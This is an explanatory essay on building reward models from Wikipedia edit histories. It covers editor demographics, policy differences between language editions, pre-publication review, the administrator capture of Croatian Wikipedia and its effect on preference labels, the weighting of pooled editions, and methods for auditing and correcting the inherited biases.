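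The researchers did not train two copies on the same audience, so some of the disagreement may be random. Its consistent direction is harder to explain by chance. In a single set of runs with a smaller model, giving both copies feedback from the whole survey population cut their disagreement from 32% to 4%.

The study also weakens the idea that each subject has its own separate weights. When the researchers removed a whole area of politics, such as economic policy, from training, the two Qwen copies still gave different answers to 40% of the questions about that area. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other models. So a group that dominates Wikipedia's disputes about one subject might affect scores on other subjects, at least in some models.

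In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) reweighted real raters. They selected 145 people from an existing pool to match American adults on seven traits, and gave each person the same total influence, however many comparisons they had made. In the two-group example, this would produce the 40% result. Models trained on the panel's preferences came closer to principles chosen by a separate representative sample of Americans than models trained on the full, unweighted pool. The panel changed both who took part and how much each person counted, so the result doesn't show how much either change contributed.

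No published study appears to measure whose opinions a reward model trained on Wikipedia edits reflects. The nearest evidence concerns how models in ORES, the service that scores edits for damage, treat editors. Halfaker and Geiger compared two types of damage model, both of which separated most damaging edits from harmless ones. When they changed the inputs so that every edit seemed to come from an unregistered or new editor, one type flagged nearly all the edits, while the other could still distinguish damaging edits from harmless ones. Even knowing exactly who made the labels would therefore not be enough to predict what a particular model had learned.

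### Do unusual editors have unusual values?

A group of editors can be very unlike the general population and still make the judgements most people would make, if the groups it over-represents and under-represents make similar choices. In the earlier calculation, women had a decision weight of 7.5%, which is 42.5 percentage points below half. By the reweighting formula, giving men and women equal weight would move the average by 1.7 points on a question where their choices differ by 4 points, and by 17 points where they differ by 40.

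Studies of paid raters suggest that such differences exist but are inconsistent. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. But the researchers tested gender, age, politics and ethnicity against five kinds of rating and found clear effects in only 7 of the 20 combinations. Gender made no clear difference to ratings of helpfulness, for example.

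Raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning also disagreed a lot about toxicity. Their agreement was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. We therefore can't infer much about how a particular editor would judge a particular sentence from the fact that most editors are men. Wikipedia's shared rules should reduce the differences further, and politically mixed groups of editors seem to write better articles.

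The objection is strong against treating the survey figures as a measurement of the reward model's values, but weaker against the possibility that editors differ from other people in ways that surveys don't record. Someone who spends evenings checking citations for free probably cares more about citations than their neighbours do, whatever their age or gender. People who find the rules tiresome tend to leave, so their later preferences don't influence the reward model.

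Editors would probably remove the librarian's unsourced sentence about the leaking roof at about the same rate whatever their gender or politics. So giving some of these groups more weight would not change the label on that edit, even if most visitors to the library would rather keep the sentence.

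## How do the judgements differ between language editions?

The librarian's unsourced sentence about the leaking roof might last much longer on a smaller Wikipedia. Editors of each language edition write and enforce their own rules, and many editions have few people to enforce them. English Wikipedia has about 175 articles for every regular contributor. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill report in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) that the Serbo-Croatian edition has 457,000 articles and has averaged only 40 active editors a month since 2016, or more than 11,000 articles per editor.

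Editions also differ in how often they renew their administrators. Denina, Aliprandi and colleagues found in *Wikipedia Community Health Dashboards* (2026) that 142 of 168 appointments on German Wikipedia went to people who had joined between 2001 and 2010.

*Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (Johnson and Lescak, 2022) describes further differences that would affect a dataset of edits. Portuguese Wikipedia requires an account to edit, so its recent history has no edits by unregistered editors. Smaller editions often lack English Wikipedia's edit filters and other tools against vandalism, although vandals may target them less. Some communities prefer a few large edits and others many small ones, so the same amount of writing can yield more preference pairs in one edition than in another.

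The sources that editors can use also vary. According to Johnson and colleagues, some communities have plenty of free news and research in their own language, from a range of viewpoints, and others have very little. Suppose the editors of a small edition can read only three of the 20 reviews of Ilse Varga's Harbour Library, including the only two hostile ones. They could follow the rule on due weight and write that most critics disliked the building. Editors of another edition who had read all 20 reviews would revert that sentence. The two editions would then produce opposite labels even though their editors had the same values.

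Editors of different language editions also fight over different subjects. *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (2013) ranked articles in ten editions by how much editors fought over them, using data from March 2010. "Jesus" was in the top ten in English, German, French and Czech. Other disputes were more local, such as those over football clubs in Spanish, Iranian politicians in Persian and far-right politics in Hungarian. *Population preferences through Wikipedia edits* (Gandica, 2018) compared 12 editions over their first ten years and found that German editors worked most on the arts and Vietnamese editors on politics. These data are old, but they suggest that a reward model could learn about football rivalries mainly from Spanish speakers and about Iranian politicians mainly from Persian speakers.

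### Which rules do the editions share?

Johnson and colleagues counted 126 editions with an NPOV page, well under half of the total. They counted an edition if it had a page whose title matched the English one, so the figure doesn't show what the pages require. An edition without such a page may still follow the principle. In *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, a June 2026 article in The Signpost, Risker writes that younger editions often treat neutrality as a core idea but have no page about it, or just link to another edition's policy, usually the English one.

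The Wikimedia Foundation began looking at these differences in 2025. A quick review at a workshop that March found "variations, inconsistencies" among the policies, according to the Foundation's *Strengthening Wikipedia's neutral point of view* (2025), and editors with extra rights described problems caused by unclear or underdeveloped policies. Johnson and colleagues cite the Foundation's fuller follow-up analysis as evidence that communities interpret NPOV somewhat differently, but they also cite research that found important similarities in how editors of some editions apply it. They don't quantify the differences or the similarities.

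The rules of the five largest editions are easier to compare. In *Rules and Rule-Making in the Five Largest Wikipedias*, Hwang and Shaw (2022) found 780 pages that set out an accepted expectation for all contributors, with possible consequences for ignoring it. They used the links between equivalent pages in different languages to see which rules the editions shared.

| Edition | Rule pages | Edits to the rules | Edits to their talk pages | Share of edits on talk pages |
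|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 313 | 266,048 | 1,091,530 | 80% |
| German | 122 | 40,591 | 138,088 | 77% |
| Japanese | 113 | 16,679 | 37,562 | 69% |
| French | 127 | 31,437 | 37,098 | 54% |
| Spanish | 105 | 27,609 | 10,237 | 27% |

Of the 780 pages, 221 (28%) had a counterpart in all four other editions and 259 (33%) had none. Counting pages overstates the overlap, because a rule shared by all five editions is counted five times. The 221 pages represent about 44 rules, while 259 rules appear in only one edition. Many of those 259 are in the English and German editions.

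However, editors use the shared rules far more. The median shared rule had links from 31,806 other pages, compared with 449 for the median local rule. So most disputes that mention a rule probably involve one that the other large editions also have, at least in name. A link between two editions' rule pages means only that they cover the same subject, so the German and Japanese versions of a rule may ask for different things. Some links between editions are also missing, which makes the editions look less alike than they are.

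Some of the similarity comes from copying. At least 16 of the 29 rules that Japanese editors created in their first year of rule-making started as translations from English. According to *Replication data release for examining how rules and rule-making across Wikipedias evolve*, a summary of the study, 50% to 80% of each edition's rules date from its first five years. *Templates and sovereignty* extends its argument about small groups of rule-writers to five editions. If that argument is right, the early editors who translated or promoted a page had a lasting influence in each language.

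The editions also differ in where people argue. Kurek and colleagues cite research finding that Spanish and French editors don't use talk pages to discuss possible edits to articles. The table fits that finding for Spanish, where only 27% of edits concerning the rules were on talk pages, but French editors discussed their rules there quite often. Johnson and Lescak point out that some communities coordinate by email or on Facebook or Telegram. A builder trying to recover the reasons behind a revert would find much more to read in English or German than in a language whose editors settle disputes in private chats.

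### How often do editors cite a policy?

Wikipedia editors are supposed to give reasons when they debate deleting an article. In *Why Should This Article Be Deleted?*, Kaffee, Arora and Augenstein (2023) collected comments from these debates on the English, German and Turkish editions, from 2005 or 2006 to 2022. Most of the English and Turkish comments that cited a policy cited the one on notability, which sets out what deserves an article, compared with slightly under half of the German ones.

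| | English | German | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that cite a policy | 21.4% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Of these, comments citing notability | 56% | 45% | 59% |
| Of these, comments in favour of deleting | 64% | 56% | 47% |
| Of these, comments in favour of keeping | 25% | 39% | 27% |

The first row suggests that English-speaking editors are about eight times as likely as German-speaking ones to cite a policy, but part of the gap may come from the method. Kaffee and colleagues searched for links starting with "WP:" or "Wikipedia:", so they would not have counted an editor who named a rule without linking to it. A search for only those two prefixes would also have missed links starting with "Vikipedi:", as the addresses of Turkish rule pages do.

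An editor who cites no policy may still be following one. Kaffee and colleagues cite earlier research which found that most arguments in deletion debates rest on a policy, even when nobody names it. But it is hard to work out which one. When someone familiar with English Wikipedia read 100 comments with the citations removed, they picked the policy the editor had cited from a list of 94 only 55% of the time.

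The last two rows are weak evidence of how strict each community is, because they cover only comments that cite a policy, and very few German or Turkish comments do. The first row matters more for a builder who wants labels with stated reasons. If editors explain article edits the same way, keeping only edits that cite a policy would remove most of the German and Turkish data and make the dataset even more dominated by English.

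### What happens when editors check changes first?

On most editions a new edit appears immediately, and other editors remove it later if they object. Some editions use FlaggedRevs, which holds back edits by new and unregistered editors until a trusted editor approves them. Until then, readers see the last approved version. German Wikipedia automatically trusts editors after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with a comment. Twenty-four editions had adopted FlaggedRevs by April 2017, when the Wikimedia Foundation stopped accepting new requests for it because of technical problems and staffing costs.

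Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, measured its effects in 17 of these editions, from German and Russian to Bengali and Esperanto. The team included some of the researchers who had studied edits made through Tor. They compared the 12 months before each edition switched the system on with the 12 months after, using the model

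outcome = the edition's usual trend + β₁ × (system on) + β₂ × (system on) × (month).

Here β₁ is the sudden jump when the system starts, and β₂ is the change in the trend afterwards. The researchers measured outcomes in standard deviations, a measure of how much an edition's monthly figures normally vary, so that a small edition counted as much as a large one. None of the changes in trend was statistically significant. The jumps were as follows:

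| Outcome | Unregistered editors | First edits with an account | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| All reverted edits | −0.54 | 0.02 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits reverted | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.33 |
| Number of edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

The system clearly kept bad edits away from readers, which was its main purpose. It is less clear whether it led people to write better edits, since the share that other editors reverted hardly changed for the two groups under review. Unregistered editors made fewer edits. The paper describes this drop as no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests, but its p-value of 0.003 is below the corrected threshold of 0.00625. Newcomers became about 2% less likely to return within 60 days, a small effect compared with what editors had feared.

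The study could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.4 standard deviations, so it may have missed smaller ones. The number of reviewers and the wait for review also varied widely between editions. German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with the right to review edits, and unregistered editors waited a median of two hours, while Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days.

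Review before publication makes beginners' surviving edits more useful as training data, because their survival is better evidence that someone judged them acceptable. On German Wikipedia, a trusted editor has to approve a beginner's edit, and the software records the approval, whereas on English Wikipedia the edit may survive because nobody looked at it. However, reviewers look mainly for vandalism and obvious mistakes and may not consider whether a paragraph is fair. Edits by trusted editors go through automatically, so their survival is no more informative on German Wikipedia than elsewhere.

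Reviewers reject an edit by reverting it, so rejected edits still enter the page history and can become preference pairs. But on Russian Wikipedia, a bad edit could wait two weeks for review, hidden from ordinary readers, and a reward model builder who measured quality by how long text lasted would count that time in the edit's favor. Switching on the review system also sent old edits to reviewers, and reverts of unregistered editors' work jumped that month. Some of those reverts removed older text that had seemed to be accepted.

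### How a small group took over Croatian Wikipedia

These arrangements all depend on editors being able to object to each other's decisions. On Croatian Wikipedia, a small group of administrators made this nearly impossible from at least 2011 until 2020. To find out how, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including editors from the Croatian and Serbian editions and volunteers who work across many languages.

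Croatian Wikipedia's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time, one of these was practically the only active "bureaucrat", an editor who can appoint and remove administrators. Another built a personal following and coordinated it on the chat services Discord and Telegram. According to an interviewee, this second administrator installed friendly colleagues in powerful positions, including two who could see the technical data that show whether several accounts belong to one person. One of the two later fabricated such data. The group also used extra accounts to rig administrator elections.

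One editor described "admins who behave like medieval lords", and the edition had few written rules to stop them. Its page about administrators had no procedure for removing one, and the edition had no policy on when to block people.

The group used this power to promote the views of the Croatian far right, especially about the Second World War. The clearest example is the article on Jasenovac, a camp run by the Ustasha. This fascist movement ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state and killed hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the much lower death tolls claimed by known deniers the same weight as historians' estimates.

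Editors who objected faced reverts, blocks and bans. An administrator cited a rule against hate speech when blocking someone for pointing out the edition's far-right bias. Another editor said administrators watched for edits about LGBT subjects and repeatedly deleted them over technicalities of language or style.

Serbian Wikipedia had a similar language and history and was an equally attractive target, but nobody took it over. One of its founders made people administrators after a month of editing and bureaucrats after two. This brought in people with different politics, and one editor estimated a roughly even split between liberals and right-wingers. Its editors wrote rules for removing administrators and required voters in administrator elections to have had an account for at least three months. It also had an active local organisation, Wikimedia Serbia, whose work drew outside attention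 to the edition.

The Serbo-Croatian edition escaped capture for a different reason. Kharazian and colleagues argue that it was hardly worth capturing. It had fewer readers than the Croatian and Serbian editions, and some of its editors had left the national editions because they were tired of nationalist disputes. The Bosnian edition's small audience also made it a less attractive target. Kurek and colleagues, citing earlier work, instead describe the Serbo-Croatian edition as resilient.

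This explanation fits the facts, but it is based on only a few editions and on participants' memories of events that many of them had strong feelings about. Serbian Wikipedia was also larger, averaging 318 active editors a month to Croatian Wikipedia's 181, though some of that gap arose because editors left as a result of the capture. No edition was free of nationalist bias. For example, an early version of the Serbian article on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre played down the killings.

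The takeover ended mainly because volunteers kept objecting. Editors documented the abuses publicly on Meta-Wiki, a site where people from all editions discuss common problems. By 2020, many of the administrators had lost their positions, and the worst offenders were banned from Wikipedia. The Foundation published its own assessment in 2021, calling the case "project capture". By July 2022, the edition had adopted basic rules for administrators, but its blocking policy was still a proposal that October.

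Editors have reported similar problems in other language editions. In a discussion about Azerbaijani Wikipedia, editors described abusive blocks, decisions made in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and distorted articles about the Armenian genocide. The discussion ended in July 2019 with the removal of one administrator. People have also complained publicly about the Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions.

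### What would a reward model learn from the captured years?

In a hypothetical example from 2018, an editor changes "collection and labour camp" to "concentration and extermination camp" in the Croatian article and cites a historian. An administrator reverts the edit and blocks the editor. The two descriptions are real. A dataset of reverts would include them as a pair, with the false one as the preferred text, and training on it would raise the reward model's score for the false description.

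The usual precautions would make little difference. A rule that counts only reverts nobody undoes would still count this one, because the person most likely to undo it could no longer edit. Schick and colleagues' method discards reverted edits, so it would drop the correction and could keep the edit that introduced the false description. Sarkar and colleagues' formula would mark the correction as damaging. Askell and colleagues' method would leave out the revert unless the administrator had called the correction vandalism.

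Blocks also prevent the nearly even split of labels that a long edit war would produce, because one side disappears after the first round.

Later corrections might not repair the dataset. A search for matching checksums would miss a clean-up that rewrote the article, and the mwreverts tool's default limit of 15 revisions is probably too low to connect a 2020 correction with a 2017 edit. The captors' edits could therefore remain in the data as unreverted improvements.

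If a builder does include the clean-up edits, the reward model trains on both those and the captors' edits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 pairs in the dataset favour the captors' account of the war and 100 favour the historians' accurate account. The captors' account is preferred in 75% of the pairs, so the loss is lowest when the model scores it log 3, or about 1.1, higher than the historians' account.

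The problem would also be hard to notice. "Collection and labour camp" contains no insults or emotional adjectives, and the article cited sources. A model that had learned only what neutral writing sounds like would have no basis for scoring the phrase low. Most Croatian edits in those years probably had nothing to do with the war, so the reward model's average accuracy on the Croatian data could look normal. A model that had learned the preferences of the editors who had captured the wiki would score better on held-out pairs from the same years than one that had not.

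### Would a global neutrality standard help?

In March 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation announced a working group to consider common standards for neutral point of view (NPOV) policies. JPxG, Oltrepier and HaeB wrote in *WMF to explore "common standards" for NPOV policies*, in The Signpost, that this would be the first time the Foundation had tried to lead a review of a core content policy in all languages. When JPxG asked whether the standards would be compulsory, a Foundation employee described the group's plans but didn't answer.

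The working group published its proposal for discussion on 17 June 2026. Risker explains that it is meant for small and young editions whose editors have no time to write a policy or translate the long English one. Under the proposal, which is only a few sentences long, articles should be impartial and should summarise the information and points of view in reliable published sources. The standard is "not negotiable", and neither consensus among editors nor any other policy can override it. Editions can write their own policy, put the principle in their editing guidelines or refer to the standard. English Wikipedia wouldn't have to change anything.

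The editor ToBeFree objected that the standard would not fix the problems that prompted it. ToBeFree wrote that discussions about consensus often turn into votes, and that the results differ between editions. A global policy would still rely on the same discussions, so ToBeFree called its claimed exemption from consensus "mostly symbolic".

The Croatian case supports this objection. The group that captured Croatian Wikipedia broke neutrality principles that all Wikipedias already shared, and another sentence about impartiality would probably not have stopped them. Serbian Wikipedia's advantages were limits on administrators, fair elections and a mixture of political views, and the proposed standard provides none of these. The standard could still help volunteers from other editions challenge a group of administrators, because they could cite a text that local editors could not vote away.

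When the Foundation announced the project in 2025, another editor had raised the opposite concern, that central control would make Wikipedia easier to capture because there would be only one institution to influence. The independence of the language editions keeps the capture of one from spreading to the others, but it also left Croatian editors with little help for most of a decade.

The discussion was due to close on 15 July 2026. The Signpost's next news report, on 2 August, did not cover the neutrality standard (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union*), and searches found no later announcement of an outcome. Until an outcome is announced, builders should assume that each edition's own policy and habits still apply.

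### Whose norms win when a builder pools the editions?

Anyone who trains one reward model on several language editions has to decide how much weight to give each one. The arithmetic is the same as for weighting groups of editors within one edition.

In an invented example, a dataset has 920,000 pairs from one large edition and 20,000 from each of four small ones. When only a local newspaper has reported a complaint about a building, editors of the large edition leave it out of the building's article in 70% of their decisions, and editors of each small edition in 30%.

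If the builder pools the pairs in proportion to edits, the large edition has 92% of the weight:

0.92 × 0.70 + 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.668.

If every edition has equal weight, the large one has 20%:

0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.38.

The first mixture favours leaving the complaints out, with a score gap of 0.70, while the second favours including them, with a gap of −0.49. Proportional pooling reproduces the large edition's norm almost unchanged, even though four of the five communities reject it.

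Equal weighting looks fairer until something goes wrong in a small edition. Suppose a few administrators who dislike criticism of public buildings take over one of the four, and it now leaves complaints out 95% of the time:

| Mixture | Share for leaving complaints out | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to edits | 66.8% | 0.70 |
| Equal | 38.0% | −0.49 |
| In proportion to edits, one small edition captured | 68.1% | 0.76 |
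| Equal, one small edition captured | 51.0% | 0.04 |

The takeover shifts the proportional mixture by 1.3 percentage points and the equal mixture by 13, which is enough to reverse the ranking. Under equal weighting, a pair from a small edition counts 46 times as much as a pair from the large one. An enthusiast who made 2,000 of a small edition's 20,000 decisions would have 2% of the total weight, compared with 0.2% under proportional weighting.

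Real editions are less unequal at the top than in this example, but there are many more small ones. Denina and colleagues list the sizes of the history files for November 2025, which roughly indicate activity, though they cover more than edits to articles. English accounts for 34% of the data from 358 editions, and German, the next largest, for 6%. Under equal weighting, English would fall to 0.3%, and the 348 editions outside the ten with the most users would rise from 36% to 97%. Many of those 348 have only a handful of people checking edits.

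Giving hundreds of language editions equal weight would not remove the influence of English norms from a reward model. Small editions often link to the English neutrality policy instead of writing their own, and their editors translate many articles from English. If nobody changes a translated paragraph, it still reflects the choices of English-speaking editors, so the training data could count some of the same judgements many times.

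The calculation also assumes that the reward model learns one score gap for all languages. The language of a text is part of the model's input, so with enough data it could learn to score leaving complaints out higher in the large edition's language (a gap of 0.85) and including them higher in the others (−0.85). But the 20,000 pairs cover thousands of subjects, and few pairs would concern complaints about buildings. On a question that a small edition has rarely debated, the model's scores would depend on its base model or on what it had learned from other languages, and 92% of the pairs in a proportional pool come from the large edition.

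## Can the inherited judgements be measured and corrected?

The usual alternative to using editors' decisions is to hire raters, who are also few and unrepresentative. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had candidates rank sample answers and looked for people who agreed with the researchers' own rankings roughly 75% of the time or more. When labelling training data, the contractors followed written instructions that put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. In most cases only one contractor judged each comparison, and contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the model reflects "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as the contractors'.

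Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, read the public documents for six families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found little about how companies select raters, especially for recent models. Two early projects published figures that we can compare with the surveys of Wikipedia's editors:

| | InstructGPT contractors | Anthropic's raters, 2022 | Wikipedia editors |
|---|---|---|---|
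| Men | 50% | About half | 80% (2024) |
| Nationality or location | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | All in the United States | 81.1% in the Global North (2018) |
| Education | 89% with a degree | Over 70% with a degree | 85% with some education beyond secondary school (2018) |
| Age | 74% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or under | Median between 35 and 44 (2018) |

The InstructGPT figures come from only 19 people who answered a voluntary survey. Both groups of raters were more evenly split between men and women than Wikipedia's editors are, but Anthropic's raters all lived in one country. Raters and editors can also influence the same model. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic's 2022 reward models learned from web data, including data from Wikipedia, before they learned from the raters.

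Some newer projects recruit more carefully. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and balanced the samples by age, gender and ethnicity. But this is a research dataset. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no openly released model has come with its full human preference data and collection methods. The public also doesn't know how much of the feedback behind the latest models comes from other AI systems.

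The main advantage of editors over company raters is that outsiders can check their work. Anyone can read the rule behind editor C's removal of the quarrel from the Ilse Varga article, look at C's other edits, and object on the talk page. Companies usually keep their raters' individual choices private. But a rater is supposed to read both texts, while an editor who clicks "rollback" may have read neither. A company can also show the same pair to ten people, ask their age and country, and choose questions like the ones its users ask.

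Raters' labels can be unreliable too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that shared working conditions could push many raters' labels in the same direction.

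### How to audit the reward model

An audit would start with pairs that the builder kept out of training, grouped by language edition, topic, the editors' experience and the reason given in the edit summary. The builder should set aside whole articles, so that the same dispute doesn't appear in both the training and the test data. For each group, the auditor calculates how often the reward model scores the recorded winner higher (its accuracy) and the average gap between the winner's score and the loser's.

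Accuracy measures how well the model reproduces editors' decisions, including bad ones, so high accuracy on the captured years of Croatian Wikipedia would be a warning sign. The score gap measures how strongly the model prefers one version of a text to another. Suppose the model agrees with editors on 75% of edits about both tone and sources, but the average gap is 1.5 for tone and 0.2 for sources. A writing model trained on these scores would be rewarded much more for changing its tone than for improving its sourcing.

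The auditor can also compare the model's accuracy on pairs where an experienced editor's text beat a newcomer's with its accuracy on pairs where the newcomer's text won. If the model is right on 85% of the first group and 50% of the second, it may have learned to prefer the way experienced editors write, even where editors chose the newcomer's version.

These comparisons need a lot of data. Five editions, six topics, three levels of experience and four kinds of reason make 360 combinations. If the 14,000 pairs that Askell and colleagues set aside were spread evenly, each combination would have about 39. At a true accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 4.5 points would take 400 pairs per combination, or 144,000 in total, so varying one or two characteristics at a time is more practical.

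Another test is to change only the subject's gender or country and see whether the scores change. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, ran a similar test on an openly available reward model. The model scored the same answer to two versions of a prompt that differed only in a person's gender or race, where neither should have mattered. The answer scored higher with the male version in 73.8% of comparisons and with the white version in 69.0%.

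The average difference was about 0.24 points for both gender and race. By itself, this would not affect the training method studied, which compares only answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored answers higher, by about 0.15 points for gender and 0.09 for race, when they were paired with the version of the prompt they were written for. Training could therefore teach a writing model to answer the two versions differently.

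For an edit-derived reward, the auditor would change the subject in both texts of a pair and compare the gaps. Suppose one sentence about Ilse Varga is neutral and the other calls her "abrasive". The auditor rewrites both about an equally fictional Karl Varga and might get either of these results:

| Subject | Neutral sentence | Sentence with "abrasive" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
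| Karl, if all scores rise equally | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Karl, if the judgement changes | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

In the last row, the model penalises "abrasive" almost three times as much for a man as for a woman. An equal rise in all scores for men matters less, but it could still have an effect if a user asks for a biography of any architect, because the writing model could score higher by choosing a man.

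Demir and colleagues changed the words with fixed rules, which replaced terms such as "she" and "he" but not first names or subtler clues. In 379 of their 2,582 pairs of prompts, the right answer should also change, as with requests for notable female or male filmmakers. Similarly, moving a Wikipedia article's subject from Austria to Kenya changes which laws and newspapers are relevant. Even an unjustified difference may come from the base model rather than from editors. To find out, the builder could train the same base model on other preference data and repeat the test.

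Finally, people who had no part in the edits should relabel a sample of them. They would first see the two versions in random order, without the editors' names or reasons, and choose the better one or say they can't tell. Then they would see the sources and the relevant rule, and choose again. If they first prefer the version with the librarian's sentence about the leaking roof, but switch to the version without it after reading the verifiability policy, the label reflects Wikipedia's rule more than an unusual preference among editors.

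Better grammar could distort the results. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare GPT-4's neutral rewrites with editors' versions, the crowdworkers also found GPT-4's more fluent 61% of the time. Correcting the grammar in both texts beforehand would reduce this distortion. The auditor should also repeat some questions to find inconsistent readers, and report the results with and without those readers.

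### What each correction costs

The simplest correction is to keep only labels with broad support, for example where at least three editors restored the same text and nobody later removed it. This would remove many labels that reflect one editor's mistake or grudge, but also most of the contested judgements that the builder wanted to correct. Most of the remaining pairs would probably involve vandalism on busy pages, because neglected articles rarely have three active editors. On contested questions, the reward model would then depend more on its base model. Broad support can also mislead, since three allied administrators on Croatian Wikipedia could easily have met this requirement.

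Reweighting keeps the contested pairs but changes how much they count. If group g made a share w_g of the decisions and the builder wants it to have a share t_g, each of its pairs gets the weight

weight = t_g / w_g.

In the earlier example, where one group made 900 decisions and the other 100, equal influence requires weights of about 0.56 and 5. One mistake by the smaller group then counts as much as nine by the larger. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the effective sample size:

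effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Here it is 360, so the 1,000 weighted pairs are about as informative as 360 pairs with equal weights.

Reweighting is worth doing only if the groups disagree. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose between actions in short scenarios, and their choices were consistent across all the recorded demographic groups. If the same is true of editors, reweighting by experience or language edition, for which the data are public, may matter more than reweighting by age or gender. The builder still has to decide which population the weights should represent, such as Wikipedia's readers, the speakers of a language or the users of an AI product.

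Training a separate reward model for each language edition would avoid averaging their norms, but many editions have too few pairs to outweigh the base model's influence. Where a group has captured an edition, a model trained only on that edition would also learn the group's preferences, with no data from other editions to dilute them.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that developers can adjust to the preferences of particular groups, though someone would still have to choose the groups. A written instruction may not be enough to adjust a model. Elle tested seven general-purpose reward models and found no evidence that prompts could steer them away from their existing social biases.

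### Accounting for edits that nobody checked

None of these corrections distinguishes an edit that people approved from one that nobody noticed. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study a similar problem with chatbots. People who copy an answer probably liked it, but those who don't copy it may have liked it too. The researchers describe each case as

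copied = liked × acted,

where each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no. "Acted" means that the person was in a position to give feedback, and would have copied a good answer. A copied answer must have a 1 for both. An answer that nobody copied could have a 0 for either or both.

Their method trains two estimators on top of a language model. One estimates y, the chance that the person liked the answer, and the other estimates t, the chance that the person acted. For an answer that wasn't copied, the chance that the person liked it anyway is

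y(1 − t) / (1 − yt).

If y is 0.6 and t is 0.3, an answer that wasn't copied has a 51% chance of being liked, so the lack of a copy is weak evidence of dislike. If t is 0.9, the chance falls to 13%. In the first case, training treats the answer as 51% liked and 49% disliked. The program then updates both estimators and recalculates the chances.

Wang and colleagues prove that this gives the right loss on average if the estimated chances are correct. On a safety dataset, their method explained 79% of the variation in people's preferences, compared with 55% for a method that treated answers nobody copied as disliked. However, they simulated the copying by taking datasets of explicit ratings and randomly choosing which positive ones to train the model on.

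For Wikipedia, the equivalent equation would be

reverted = bad × acted.

For surviving edits, this gives the same formula as in the earlier example of watched and neglected pages, except that the model estimates the chances separately for each edit. An unreverted edit to a quiet article about a provincial library might get a label close to 50%, which is more realistic than counting it as approved.

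However, the method's assumptions don't fit Wikipedia well. Wang and colleagues assume that a copy always shows approval, and leave accidental clicks for future research. The equivalent assumption for Wikipedia is that every reverted edit was bad. But patrollers sometimes revert good edits, and the method would treat those edits as certainly bad.

The calculation also assumes that people are equally likely to act on a good edit and a bad one when the model is given the same text for both. But a patroller may notice a problem that the model can't detect, such as a fake source, and be more likely to revert the edit as a result. In the simulation, the chance of acting depended on people's true preferences and the method still worked well, so it may tolerate some violation of this assumption.

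A harder problem is that the revert rate shows only the chance that an edit is bad multiplied by the chance that editors catch a bad edit. If editors revert 10% of the edits to an article, it could be that half of the edits are bad and editors catch a fifth of those, or that a fifth are bad and editors catch half. To separate the two chances, a builder needs something that changes how closely people check edits without changing the edits themselves. The coloured flags that ORES gives to suspicious edits come close, and German Wikipedia's review of beginners' edits could also help.

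Even a perfect correction would only estimate what the people who usually check edits would do if they checked all of them. It would not show whether other people would make the same choices.

### Missing information and missing people

Reweighting by gender or country requires information that most editors don't disclose. An unregistered editor's IP address used to give a rough location. The Signpost reported in October 2025 that English Wikipedia would introduce temporary accounts on 4 November, and according to Wikipedia's temporary accounts page, an unregistered editor now appears under a name such as ~2025-82295-62 instead of an IP address.

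The change protects editors from risks such as political persecution. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Prepares for Increase in Threats to US Editors from Musk* explains that a public IP address can also help someone who wants to sue over an edit. Administrators and some other editors can still see the addresses, but Wikipedia's temporary account IP viewer policy lets them do so only to deal with policy violations, and the software logs each use. Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* reports that a later revision of the policy bars them from directly linking an account to its address in the public reason for a block.

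IP addresses on older edits remain visible, according to the community discussion *Temporary account IP viewer*. Reward model builders can use them to estimate where unregistered editors were before temporary accounts replaced public IP addresses, but not where later ones were. Weights based on the older edits will gradually become outdated.

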